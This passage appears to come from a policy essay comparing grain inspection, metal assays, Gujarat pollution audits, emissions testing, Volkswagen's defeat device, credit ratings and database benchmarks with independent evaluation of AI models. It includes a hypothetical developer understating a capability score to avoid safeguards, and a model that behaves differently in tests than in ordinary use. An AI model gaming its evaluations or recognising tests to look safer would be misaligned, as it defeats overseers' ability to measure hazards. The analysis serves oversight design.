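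Exporters continued to pay fees for inspection and weighing, as GAO had recommended, while Congress pays for developing the standards. Much of the money still came from the same companies, but the law gave them less influence over the people they were paying. The fees have caused a different problem. The inspection service must keep three to six months of costs in reserve, and at least one of its accounts fell short in every year from 2021 to 2024.

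Federal inspectors had less reason to please the grain companies, but that didn't make them good at the job, and the new service took time to become effective. GAO's *Progress and Problems in Implementing the Grain Standards Act of 1976* (1978) reports that the service's Washington office had only 65% of its planned staff in January 1978. A later GAO review, *Federal Export Grain Inspection And Weighing Programs*, found some improvement, but also standards that were too lenient and poorly trained staff who often left. Certificates still didn't always fully disclose insects or low-quality grain.

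Grades create a temptation to adjust results near the boundary between two grades, where a small change in the measurement can make a large difference to the price. GAO describes an illegal practice called "line grading", in which inspectors adjust a result on or near the line, usually in favour of the company paying for the inspection. Alder's rule for Heron has the same weakness, since a score of 57% avoids the extra safeguards that a score of 60% would trigger.

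### Two assays and an umpire

Mines that sell gold or metal ore to a refiner have a more equal arrangement. Each side measures the metal content of its part of the same sample, a test called an assay. If the two results differ by no more than an agreed amount, called the splitting limit, the price depends on their average. Otherwise, an independent laboratory called the umpire does a third assay. One contract in Law Insider's *Common use of ASSAYING Clause in Contracts* sets the limit at 0.5 percentage points for zinc and 30 grams a tonne for silver.

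Suppose a mine sends a refiner 3,000 troy ounces of metal, with a splitting limit of 0.10 percentage points for gold. The mine's assay is 80.12% gold and the refiner's is 80.04%. The difference of 0.08 points is within the limit, so they use the average, 80.08%, and the refiner pays for 2,402.4 ounces of gold.

If the refiner's result were 79.96% instead, the difference would be 0.16 percentage points and the batch would go to the umpire. If the umpire then found 80.09% and the contract made that figure final, the refiner would pay for 2,402.7 ounces. It would also pay for the umpire's assay if the contract had a clause, like one in Law Insider, that charges the side whose result was further from the umpire's.

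This arrangement doesn't require either side to be impartial. If both laboratories really found 80.08%, the refiner could report a lower figure and stay within the limit. But averaging the two reports halves the effect of understating the result, so the refiner could gain at most 0.05 points, or 1.5 ounces. At $4,000 an ounce, that is $6,000 on a batch worth $9.6 million, and the mine can overstate its own result.

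A refiner could much more easily adjust its own result in its favour if it saw the mine's result first. Umicore, which refines precious metals, has the two sides exchange results at the same time and keeps a separate sample for the umpire, according to its *guideline for resolving refining settlement discrepancies* (2024). Some contracts have umpires take turns and exclude any that already work for either side on that batch, according to Law Insider's *Designation of Umpire Sample Clauses*. This makes it harder for a company to reward a favourable umpire with more work.

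The limit has to suit the material. Murray, in *Deleterious Metals & Their Impact on Splitting Limits & Assay Exchanges*, describes a way to calculate it from how much repeat assays vary:

splitting limit = *t* × *S* × √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂).

Here *S* is the standard deviation of repeat assays, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of repeats in the two laboratories, and *t* comes from a standard statistical table. If *S* is 0.04 points and each laboratory does four assays, *t* is 2.45 for 95% confidence, and the limit is about 0.07 points.

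Murray, who works for the refiner Asahi, compared two mines with the same limit of 0.10%. One produced fairly clean metal, and 5% of its batches went to an umpire. The other's metal contained arsenic and lead, which made assays vary much more, and 27% of its batches did. The formula would have raised the second mine's limit to 0.32% and cut its umpire cases to 8%. A limit needs to be wide enough that ordinary noise doesn't send batches to the umpire, but narrow enough to catch real bias.

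Asahi won 80% of the umpire cases for one mine and 86% for the other. Murray calls the mines' laboratories excellent and attributes Asahi's success to its greater resources and specialisation. Asahi had also repeated assays or tested extra samples for 80% of the batches with arsenic and lead. The mines had the same right to an assay as the refiner, but their assays weren't as good.

### Where the comparisons hold for AI

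Training compute resembles weight in that it has a unit and people can calculate it once they agree on what to count. But it can't be measured again after a training run ends, so outsiders have to watch the run or rely on records made at the time. A developer could borrow from the metal trade by sealing saved models and data from the run for an umpire, who could repeat parts of the run if the developer and a regulator disagreed about the total.

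Averaging is less suitable for compute because legal duties begin at a threshold. A small error in a gold assay changes the price slightly, but a small error near 10²⁵ FLOP can decide whether a European developer has to notify the Commission. Suppose Alder's honest estimate is 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the regulator's is 1.2 × 10²⁵. The average is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. If Alder lowered its estimate by 12% to 7.9 × 10²⁴, the average would fall just below 10²⁵. It would be better to send every case near the threshold to an umpire, even when the two sides nearly agree.

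A capability is like a grade, because someone has to decide which tasks represent it and what score is high enough, and people can reasonably disagree about both. But a model is easier to retest than grain, because testing doesn't use it up and every copy of the same version is identical. An umpire could keep a sealed copy for years, if the company allowed it and someone checked that it was the version customers received.

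The bigger difference is elicitation. Two good gold assays should vary around the true value, so their average is usually a better estimate than either alone. But when testers measure what a model can do at its best, most of their mistakes make the score too low. Alder's first attempt with Heron gave 31% and its later ones reached 57%. The average of the two, 44%, is a poor estimate of what Heron can do at its best. Further elicitation can raise the best score so far but can't lower it.

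For a hazard test, the two sides should use the higher score, but only if it holds up on new questions, since part of any best score may be luck. An umpire who gets a lower score hasn't shown that the higher one was wrong, because the umpire may have been worse at prompting the model. Even if all three laboratories get low scores, someone else may later do better. So the umpire system can't settle what a model is unable to do, though it can settle what a batch of gold is worth.

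Averaging makes more sense for a business that wants to know how well Heron will do that business's work under fixed conditions. The buyer and Alder could each test Heron on tasks from the same pool and average their scores, with an umpire for large disagreements. But AI tests are much less precise than gold assays. With 200 tasks each and a success rate of 57%, the two scores could differ by nearly 10 points by chance (1.96 × √(2 × 0.57 × 0.43 ÷ 200)). Each side would need about 4,700 tasks to reduce this to 2 points.

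Such a buyer can partly replace a checkweigher, because it loses money if Heron's score is too high and can take its business elsewhere. Rivals can also partly fill that role, but neither buyers nor rivals have much reason to check whether a hazard score is too low.

The people who would be harmed by a dangerous model have no checkweigher. The miners at a pit knew who they were, suffered the same loss every payday and could meet to elect one. Victims of a future biological attack can't do any of this, because nobody knows who they will be. A government can act for them and collect the cost through taxes, much as the 1887 law made every miner who benefited pay his share. But officials would need the equivalent of the checkweigher's shelter, desk and test weights, which for AI means access to the model and enough computing power to test it properly.

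Outside evaluators would also need protection from dismissal. Coal owners eventually had to go to court to remove a checkweigher, but an AI company can generally drop an outside evaluator if their contract allows it. A company that did this after a bad report would be using much the same power that Parliament took away from coal owners over 34 years.

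## Does it matter who chooses and pays the checker?

British miners won a checker whom the owner couldn't easily dismiss, but nobody set up a fair comparison with pits where the owner did all the weighing. Pollution auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat offers such a comparison. The state has required many factories to hire pollution auditors since 1996. In 2009, its regulator let economists take the choice of auditor away from about half the factories in a large sample.

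### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Under the usual system, a factory hired a private firm to visit three times a year, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules looked strict. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing a false report. A factory that filed no report could lose its water and electricity.

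*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how badly this worked. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800. Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples. The Board thought the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them. Factory owners then went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the Board ignored the reports, but they lost.

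The low price was a warning that anyone could have noticed without measuring any pollution. Readers can check AI evaluations in the same way. If an evaluator's fee, computing budget or time on site is too small for the testing its report describes, readers should doubt the report whatever it concludes.

### Taking the choice away from the factory

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under new rules for two years, while the other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new rules changed four things:

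1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within two weeks. The colleges audited a different class of plant, so they weren't competing with the firms they checked.
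4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the rest 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise back-checks at some of the plants under the old rules. These checks showed how truthfully auditors reported when the plant was their customer.

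| | Plant chooses and pays | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings for airborne particles that fell just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors falsely passed | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit. False passes are the share of readings that auditors passed minus the share that back-checkers passed.

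At plants under the old rules, 59% of back-checks for airborne particles were over the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors' readings. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, which looks less suspicious than a very low reading. The back-checks didn't cluster there, as they would have if factories had been spending just enough on pollution control to stay within the law.

Across all pollutants, about 44% of readings at these plants were actually over the limit, and the auditors hid roughly two-thirds of these violations. Under the new rules they hid about one in seven, an 80% drop.

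Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, 15 of them in the second year. Under the new rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a pollutant was within the limit. The reform therefore changed how firms behaved and didn't just bring in more honest ones.

This also limits what we can learn from the experiment about AI evaluators. An auditor who invents readings for one client and takes real ones for another presumably does so knowingly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about deliberate cheating, but weaker evidence about the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues described, which might lead an honest evaluator to read an odd transcript in its client's favour.

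### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution hardly changed. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The average difference depended partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the estimate fell from 0.21 to 0.11, although they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

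Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the Board reserved its harshest penalties for them. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the Board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest auditor.

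The four economists belong to J-PAL, a research network that promotes policies its members have tested. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* says that plants cut their "emissions of air and water pollutants" by 28%, but omits that the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The economists' paper is the better source on how well the reform worked.

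Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they call these figures tentative. They also warn that two years may be too short a test, since back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors.

### Four changes in one package

The experiment had too few plants to test each change separately, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the random assignment, the central fund, the higher pay or the back-checks.

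The researchers argue that each part needed the others. Higher pay alone would achieve little, because an auditor could take the money and still invent readings, or hand some of it back to the plant. Back-checks alone would be weak if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Random assignment wouldn't be enough if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. These arguments are convincing, but they aren't empirical results.

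There is some direct evidence on two of the parts, the accuracy bonus and the back-checks. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. That suggests the bonus mattered, but anything else that changed for those plants at the same time could also have caused the jump. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, presumably because they realised it could happen again. The researchers call this evidence tentative too.

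Gujarat then adopted a version of the reforms that the experiment hadn't tested. According to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the study, the Board approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. They included random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. J-PAL adds that software now assigns the auditors, so officials have no say, and that the plants pay a fixed cost. The plants are therefore paying for audits again, but they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the price. Neither account mentions a bonus for accuracy. This version could still work well, since an auditor has little reason to please a plant that can't rehire it.

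India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued that August, require random assignment and bar auditors who have a financial interest in a project or have done other work for it. But the rules also list audits "upon assignment by the project proponent" among an auditor's tasks, which could let companies choose some of their auditors. They leave fees to later guidelines. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility.

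### A fixed price and a free choice

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State shows what can happen when a government fixes the fee and lets customers choose the tester. Drivers take their cars to a licensed private garage. The state set the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't compete on price, but they could compete for customers by passing their cars.

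*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and Hubbard had earlier found a similar pattern in California. A garage that lost a customer could lose far more than the test fee. Service and repairs for a typical Jeep, for example, cost over $2,200 a year, about half of it gross profit.

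A mechanic could cheat even on a computerised test by plugging the scanner into a different car of the same model, or by erasing the car's stored fault codes just before the test. Erasing the codes makes some of the car's self-checks show as incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. The rules allowed two incomplete checks on cars from 2000 or earlier, but only one on newer cars, which made this trick harder.

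The researchers couldn't observe cheating directly, so they tested whether garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars, after allowing for each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, an increase of that size turns about one failure in a hundred into a pass. The first competitor had about three times that effect.

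Nobody assigned competitors to garages at random, so busy areas might differ in other ways. The best evidence that competition caused the leniency comes from the cases where it had no such effect:

- Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles didn't pass more of them when other garages were near, and they had no customers to lose.
- Competition had almost no effect on luxury cars, whose owners switched garages less often.
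- It had almost no effect on cars from 2001 or later, which were about two-thirds of those tested.

The last result is the most useful for AI. A slightly stricter test removed the measurable effect of competition, even though the garages had the same customers, the same competitors and the same wish to keep their customers. If a measurer's discretion can be taken away, it may matter much less who chooses the measurer.

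New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40% stopped testing within a year. A new AI evaluator that needs its first contracts may be in a similar position, so having more evaluators may not lead to better evaluation.

Competition was probably not the main cause of leniency. Bennett and colleagues cite studies of older exhaust tests in California, Mexico and New York, which estimate that garages fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. The effect of competition, one failure in a hundred, is tiny by comparison. But a garage with no competitor within two blocks can still lose customers to garages farther away.

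In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of the checkers, including at least one at every garage, and revoked 66 licences. These audits were equivalent to back-checks without random assignment, and they didn't remove the incentive to be lenient.

### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Rating agencies once charged investors for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while it still charged investors, and rose to the same level once it charged issuers. They rose only for bonds where S&P expected larger fees or where the issuer's weaker credit made a generous rating worth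 more.

Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, since an agency paid by investors could be too harsh. But later studies also suggest that payment influences ratings. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues summarise, compared an agency paid by issuers with one paid by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. In a study of structured investments, Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that gave them, and the size of their disagreement helped to predict later downgrades. Both teams had the same customers, so distance from the customer seems to improve accuracy even when the source of the money doesn't change.

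Competition among rating agencies didn't correct the ratings. Becker and Milbourn, cited by Bennett and colleagues, found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market, as models of ratings shopping predict.

The worst rating failures involved securities backed by bundles of home loans. According to the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, 83% of the mortgage securities that Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment by issuers can't fully explain this, because issuers also paid for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds, which held up much better. The mortgage securities were newer and harder for outsiders to check. In both respects, AI capability claims seem closer to mortgage securities than to corporate bonds.

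In 2008, New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge in advance for their work, but issuers could still choose which agency to hire next time.

### Auditors after Enron

Congress made a similar choice about company accounts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 created a non-profit board to decide who may audit public companies, and to inspect and fine those auditors. The Act also limited the other services that auditors could sell to clients, and moved the hiring of auditors from managers to a committee of independent directors. Three former heads of the stock market regulator wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but the Act didn't require this, and companies still chose and paid their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of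 third-party auditors.

The evidence on whether the Act improved audits is mixed. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements after the new board began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. But the board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed for 2023, up from 40% the year before. These rates overstate the problem, because the inspectors mostly pick risky audits, and a deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, not that the accounts were wrong. They still show that careful work hasn't become routine after two decades of inspection.

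Auditors' consulting fees, one of the Act's targets, may also have been less important than they seemed. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors who earned large consulting fees from a client were less willing to warn that it might go out of business.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The American accounting reforms suggest this would do some good, but the evidence from New York's garages suggests it wouldn't fully offset customers' freedom to switch auditors.

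### Sponsors and drug trials

Drug companies usually pay for trials of their own products. A Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

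By the usual measures of trial quality, the sponsored trials were about as good as the others, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received which treatment. The difference in results probably arises elsewhere, such as when a company compares its product with a weak rival treatment or chooses which results to publish. An inspector who checked only whether the company had followed its trial plan would miss both. Some of the difference may also be innocent, because a company has good reason to pay for large trials only of products it already expects to work.

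For harmful side effects, the review found no clear difference between sponsored and other studies, but it had too few studies to rule out a large difference.

### What AI could copy from Gujarat

Gujarat is a better guide to hazard tests than coal or gold, because neither the factory nor the auditor loses from a false pass. The factory avoids a penalty and the auditor keeps a customer, while the people who breathe the air have no part in the deal. A developer and a lenient evaluator would be in the same position. AI does worse than Gujarat's air pollution on the other parts of the four-question test. Airborne particles have a unit and a standard method of measurement, and a second team can measure the same chimney again ten days later. An evaluator's opinion that a developer's safeguards are adequate has no unit, and a second evaluator may reasonably disagree with it.

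| Part of the Gujarat system | Could AI copy it now? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, set in advance and large enough for proper work | Yes | The developer also controls access and computing |
| Payment from a central fund | Yes | Voluntary contributors can stop paying |
| Random assignment | Only from a short list | Few evaluators, with different specialities |
| Back-checks | For test scores and some compute records | Judgements have no agreed right answer |
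| Pay for accuracy | Only for repeatable measurements | Two evaluators can agree and both be wrong |
| Compulsory audits, with penalties for bad results | No | Needs a law and a regulator willing to use it |

The flat fee is the easiest part of Gujarat's experiment to copy, but it isn't enough by itself. Brundage and colleagues also call for standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Anthropic has said that the money for its evaluators should eventually come from pooled or government sources. But if Anthropic paid into a fund and still picked its evaluators, it would be copying the pooled payment, which Gujarat later dropped, without the rule that companies can't choose their own auditors, which Gujarat kept.

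Random assignment needs enough evaluators to choose from. In Gujarat, 27 audit firms shared the work under the new rules in the second year. Suppose only four organisations can properly evaluate Heron. If two of them have business ties to Alder, the draw is between the other two, and if only one understands biological weapons, that part of the work can't be assigned at random. Alder might also object that an evaluator that has just worked for a competitor could leak secrets in either direction. Until there are more evaluators, it would be more realistic for an outside body to choose one and give its reasons. That would still take the decision away from Alder, which is probably more important than making it random.

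Back-checking only some evaluations is less effective when there are few of them. An audit team in Gujarat could visit up to 15 plants a year. If each audit had a 20% chance of a back-check, the team's chance of avoiding one all year would be 0.8¹⁵, or about 4%. For an AI evaluator that did three audits a year, it would be 51%. But with so few audits, back-checking every one would be affordable. For Heron, a second team could rerun a random sample of the test questions on a sealed copy of the model, with the same harness and settings. This would catch invented scores, marking mistakes and a switch of model. It wouldn't show whether better elicitation would have raised the score.

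Paying for accuracy could make that last problem worse. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings matched the back-check, which worked because measuring chimney emissions takes little ingenuity. If AI evaluators earned more by agreeing with a second team, each team would do best to use the most obvious prompts and tools, since the other would probably use them too. Both might then report 31% for Heron when a determined tester could get 57%. On a hazard test, it would be better to reward evaluators for finding abilities that others had missed, as long as the results held up on new questions.

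Gujarat's auditors also learned about their mistakes quickly. The typical back-check came ten days after the audit, early enough to affect how the auditor worked that season. A false all-clear on an AI hazard test may go unnoticed for years, and the threat of losing accreditation won't deter much if nobody finds the errors. A prompt second test therefore matters more for AI than it did for factories.

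The law behind the system is the hardest part to copy. A factory in Gujarat that refused its assigned auditor risked losing its electricity, yet about 30% of the plants under the new rules failed to file a report in each of the first two years. An AI company that has only promised to accept outside evaluators can withdraw if it dislikes the one it gets. And the dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator was already punishing extreme violations. If no regulator acts on a bad hazard score, accurate evaluators may do little to change how developers behave.

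Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. The same applies to AI, because METR spent more than two months studying a single question at Anthropic, and replacing the evaluator every year would waste much of what the last one had learned. But even a randomly assigned evaluator who stays at Alder for several years will make friends there and have past judgements to defend.

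## What if the product is built to do well on the test?

An evaluator with no personal or financial ties to Alder will still get a misleading score if Heron behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. California's state emissions laboratory had this problem with two diesel cars. The laboratory had no stake in the result and measured accurately. In its tests, both cars emitted well under the legal limit for nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that damage people's lungs, but on the road they emitted 5 to 35 times the limit.

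### Software that recognised the laboratory

A laboratory tests a car's exhaust by putting the car's driven wheels on rollers and running it through a fixed pattern of speeds. The main American pattern lasts about 31 minutes and covers 11 miles, with frequent stops. Regulators publish the pattern so that anyone can repeat a test under the same conditions. But as Contag, Li and colleagues point out in *How They Did It*, a manufacturer that knows the conditions can program a car to run cleanly only during the test.

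Volkswagen did this with engine software that compared the distance a car had covered since starting with the distance it would have covered in a published test. The software kept the emission controls fully on while the two matched and cut them back otherwise. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen's staff turned to software when they realised they couldn't design an engine that met the stricter American limit and still attracted enough buyers. Reducing NOx also produces more soot, and Contag and colleagues cite a complaint by New York's attorney general that the soot filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, when the rules required 120,000.

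Around 2012, parts began to fail in some cars, and the engineers suspected that the software was keeping the cars in test mode too long. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode. They also added a check on the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen installed the new version in customers' cars as an update and told regulators that it would help with emissions.

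Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the gap that year. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research organisation, had hired them to drive three diesel cars around California with portable measuring equipment. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) didn't name the makers in its summary, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that two of the cars were Volkswagens. The table gives NOx as a multiple of the legal limit of about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

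| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| Third car, also with urea injection | No laboratory test | 1 or less, but about 10 on hilly rural roads |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Engines usually emit more NOx after a cold start, so starting the road tests with warm engines should have lowered the road figures. But the second Volkswagen stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour, so a gentler route might have missed the problem.

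The study was cheap, with Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) listing an award of about $69,000, around a third of the budget they had proposed. However, the study didn't explain the gap between lab and road emissions, and Thompson and colleagues warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars tested. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen blamed innocent technical faults in the data and presentations it gave regulators. It admitted the truth only after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. By then it had sold most of the roughly 590,000 American cars that EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists as affected. Its American settlements and penalties had reached about $20 billion by January 2017.

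### Tests that a manufacturer can't rehearse

New York's stricter exhaust test made garages more honest by leaving them fewer choices. But when a test is fixed, a product's maker also knows exactly what to prepare for. Krisher and Daly (2015), of the Associated Press, reported that critics had called the US Environmental Protection Agency's tests predictable and outdated.

A week after it accused Volkswagen, the EPA wrote to all manufacturers. The letter, Bunker's *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (2015), told them to expect extra tests under any conditions a car might reasonably meet in normal use, but didn't say what the tests would be. The agency could have run these tests earlier, since it was relying on an existing regulation.

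Europe made a road test compulsory for new models in September 2017. Traffic, weather and hills vary, and portable instruments are less exact than a laboratory's, so the rules let a car exceed the laboratory limit on the road. DieselNet's *EU* guide to the test gives the permitted multiple of that limit as 2.1 at first, then 1.43 and later 1.10. A diesel car with a limit of 80 milligrams a kilometre could therefore emit 168, then 114, then 88. The first multiple allowed for more than measurement error. It was also meant to give manufacturers time to adapt, according to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016).

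The road test seems to have worked. Molden, who runs the emissions-testing company Emissions Analytics, reports that diesel cars' real NOx emissions on the road stayed at about 0.5 grams a kilometre from 1999 to 2017, even as the legal limits fell, and then dropped to about 0.05. Molden's company benefits if people value road tests, and exhaust technology was improving anyway, but DieselNet also credits the test with much better compliance.

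Europe also changed the checks on cars already in use. Manufacturers used to check their own cars, under rules so lenient that a model could have half its cars over the limit and still pass more than 75% of the time. ICCT's *Changes to the Motor Vehicle Type-Approval System in the European Union* (2018) describes the new rules, which required each country from 2020 to test at least one car already on the market for every 40,000 new registrations. At least a fifth of the tests had to cover emissions. A country that registers three million vehicles a year would have to do at least 75 tests, at least 15 of them on emissions. Outside organisations can also commission checks from accredited laboratories, and the authorities can examine a car's software.

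But manufacturers still directly pay the firms that test their new models. The Commission proposed ending this, but the European Parliament and the member states rejected the proposal. Diesel emissions fell anyway, which suggests that when a product is built to do well on a test, changing the test can help more than changing who pays the tester.

### Rivals who read each other's results

University researchers made the discovery public, although any of Volkswagen's competitors could have bought one of its cars and driven it with the same equipment. Some competitors may not have wanted diesel cars examined closely. Contag and colleagues found a second kind of defeat device, based on a timer, in a Fiat. German officials said that some Fiat Chrysler cars switched off their exhaust treatment after 22 minutes, slightly longer than the European laboratory test lasts. The ICCT reported in 2018 that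 the Italian authority that had approved those cars had declined to act.

Database companies went further and stopped their own customers from publishing results. In 1982, according to the trade magazine eWEEK, David DeWitt of the University of Wisconsin and two colleagues tested several databases with a benchmark they had written, and Oracle's did badly. Databricks' *Eliminating the DeWitt Clause for Database Benchmarking* (2021) says that Oracle responded with a licence term, now called the DeWitt clause, that forbids anyone to publish benchmarks of its databases, and that most other vendors copied it. Databricks competes with Oracle, but the practice is easy to confirm from the licences. Researchers who wanted to publish comparisons often had to leave out the products' names.

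Under a DeWitt clause, the people who lose from an exaggerated claim may discover the truth but can't tell anyone. Dicken, in *Transparency in benchmarking*, says that many cloud companies still restrict comparisons, and admits that PlanetScale, which published the article, used to do so too. Small Datum's *Copyleft vs the DeWitt Clause* (2020) quotes Amazon terms that let it test other companies' products and publish the results, whatever those companies' own terms say, but questions whether this would hold up in law. AI companies could restrict testing in much the same way, because outsiders can reach many leading models only through accounts that the companies control.

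Other vendors preferred to agree on rules. Eight of them and an industry analyst, Omri Serlin, founded the Transaction Processing Performance Council, or TPC, in August 1988 to set common tests for databases that handle orders, payments and the like. Common tests weren't enough. In 1993 a consultancy accused Oracle of adding an option to its database purely to raise its score. Oracle replied that it had followed the written rules, which at the time didn't forbid this. The council then banned such "benchmark specials" and created a group of certified auditors who must approve each result before a vendor can publish it. Shanley (1998), in *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*, compares this to having police and judges as well as laws. (Shanley's firm administered the council, so this is a sympathetic account.)

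The vendor pays its auditor, as factories did in Gujarat, but it also has to publish a full description of its system, often hundreds of pages long. Competitors' engineers can challenge anything in it that looks wrong. The vendor must publish the system's price too, so it can't hide the cost of winning with an enormous machine. Penalties are light. In 2009 the TPC reprimanded Oracle for breaking its advertising rules and fined it $10,000, though the embarrassment probably hurt Oracle more than the fine.

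Two other organisations rely on review by competitors. SPEC publishes tests of processor speed, and a committee of its member companies reviews results before they appear on its website. Its rules allow software tuned for speed only if the tuning helps a wider class of programs than the test itself. MLPerf measures how fast computer systems train and run AI models, so its results are directly relevant to chip makers' claims. Entrants can inspect and object to each other's submissions before publication, and the rules forbid systems from detecting the benchmark and behaving differently.

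Review by competitors can be slow. In 2024 SPEC disowned more than 2,600 published results because Intel's compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip, contained an optimisation that relied on advance knowledge of one SPEC program. AMD, Intel's main competitor, had a reason to look for the cause of the higher scores, but the makers of Intel-based servers that had submitted some of the results did not, because they gained from those scores.

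Competitors are most useful for exposing a trick that only one of them uses, because they have little reason to report a fault that helps them all. The TPC's best-known test dates from 1992. IT Jungle observed that by 2007 scores on tests of that age were far out of line with real work because the tests were too simple. Every vendor could still advertise a bigger number each year. Competitors also can't review a result that is never submitted, and a company that expects to do badly in MLPerf can stay out. They are a poor check on hazard tests because they have no commercial reason to look for harm to people who aren't customers.

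### Models that have seen the questions

AI developers train their models on much of the public internet, which includes test questions and answers. A model can then repeat an answer from its training data instead of working it out. This effect is called contamination, and it can happen without anyone at the company intending it. OpenAI's 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, found that leading models had been trained on some of its problems. Developers can delete exact copies of a test from their training data but will probably miss translations, paraphrases and discussions of the answers.

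Suppose a public coding test has 500 tasks, and the solutions to 100 of them were in Heron's training data. Heron gets all 100 right and solves half of the other 400, for a score of 60%. An independent evaluator who runs the test perfectly will also measure 60%, and so will anyone who back-checks the evaluator. But a customer with new tasks will find that Heron solves only 50%.

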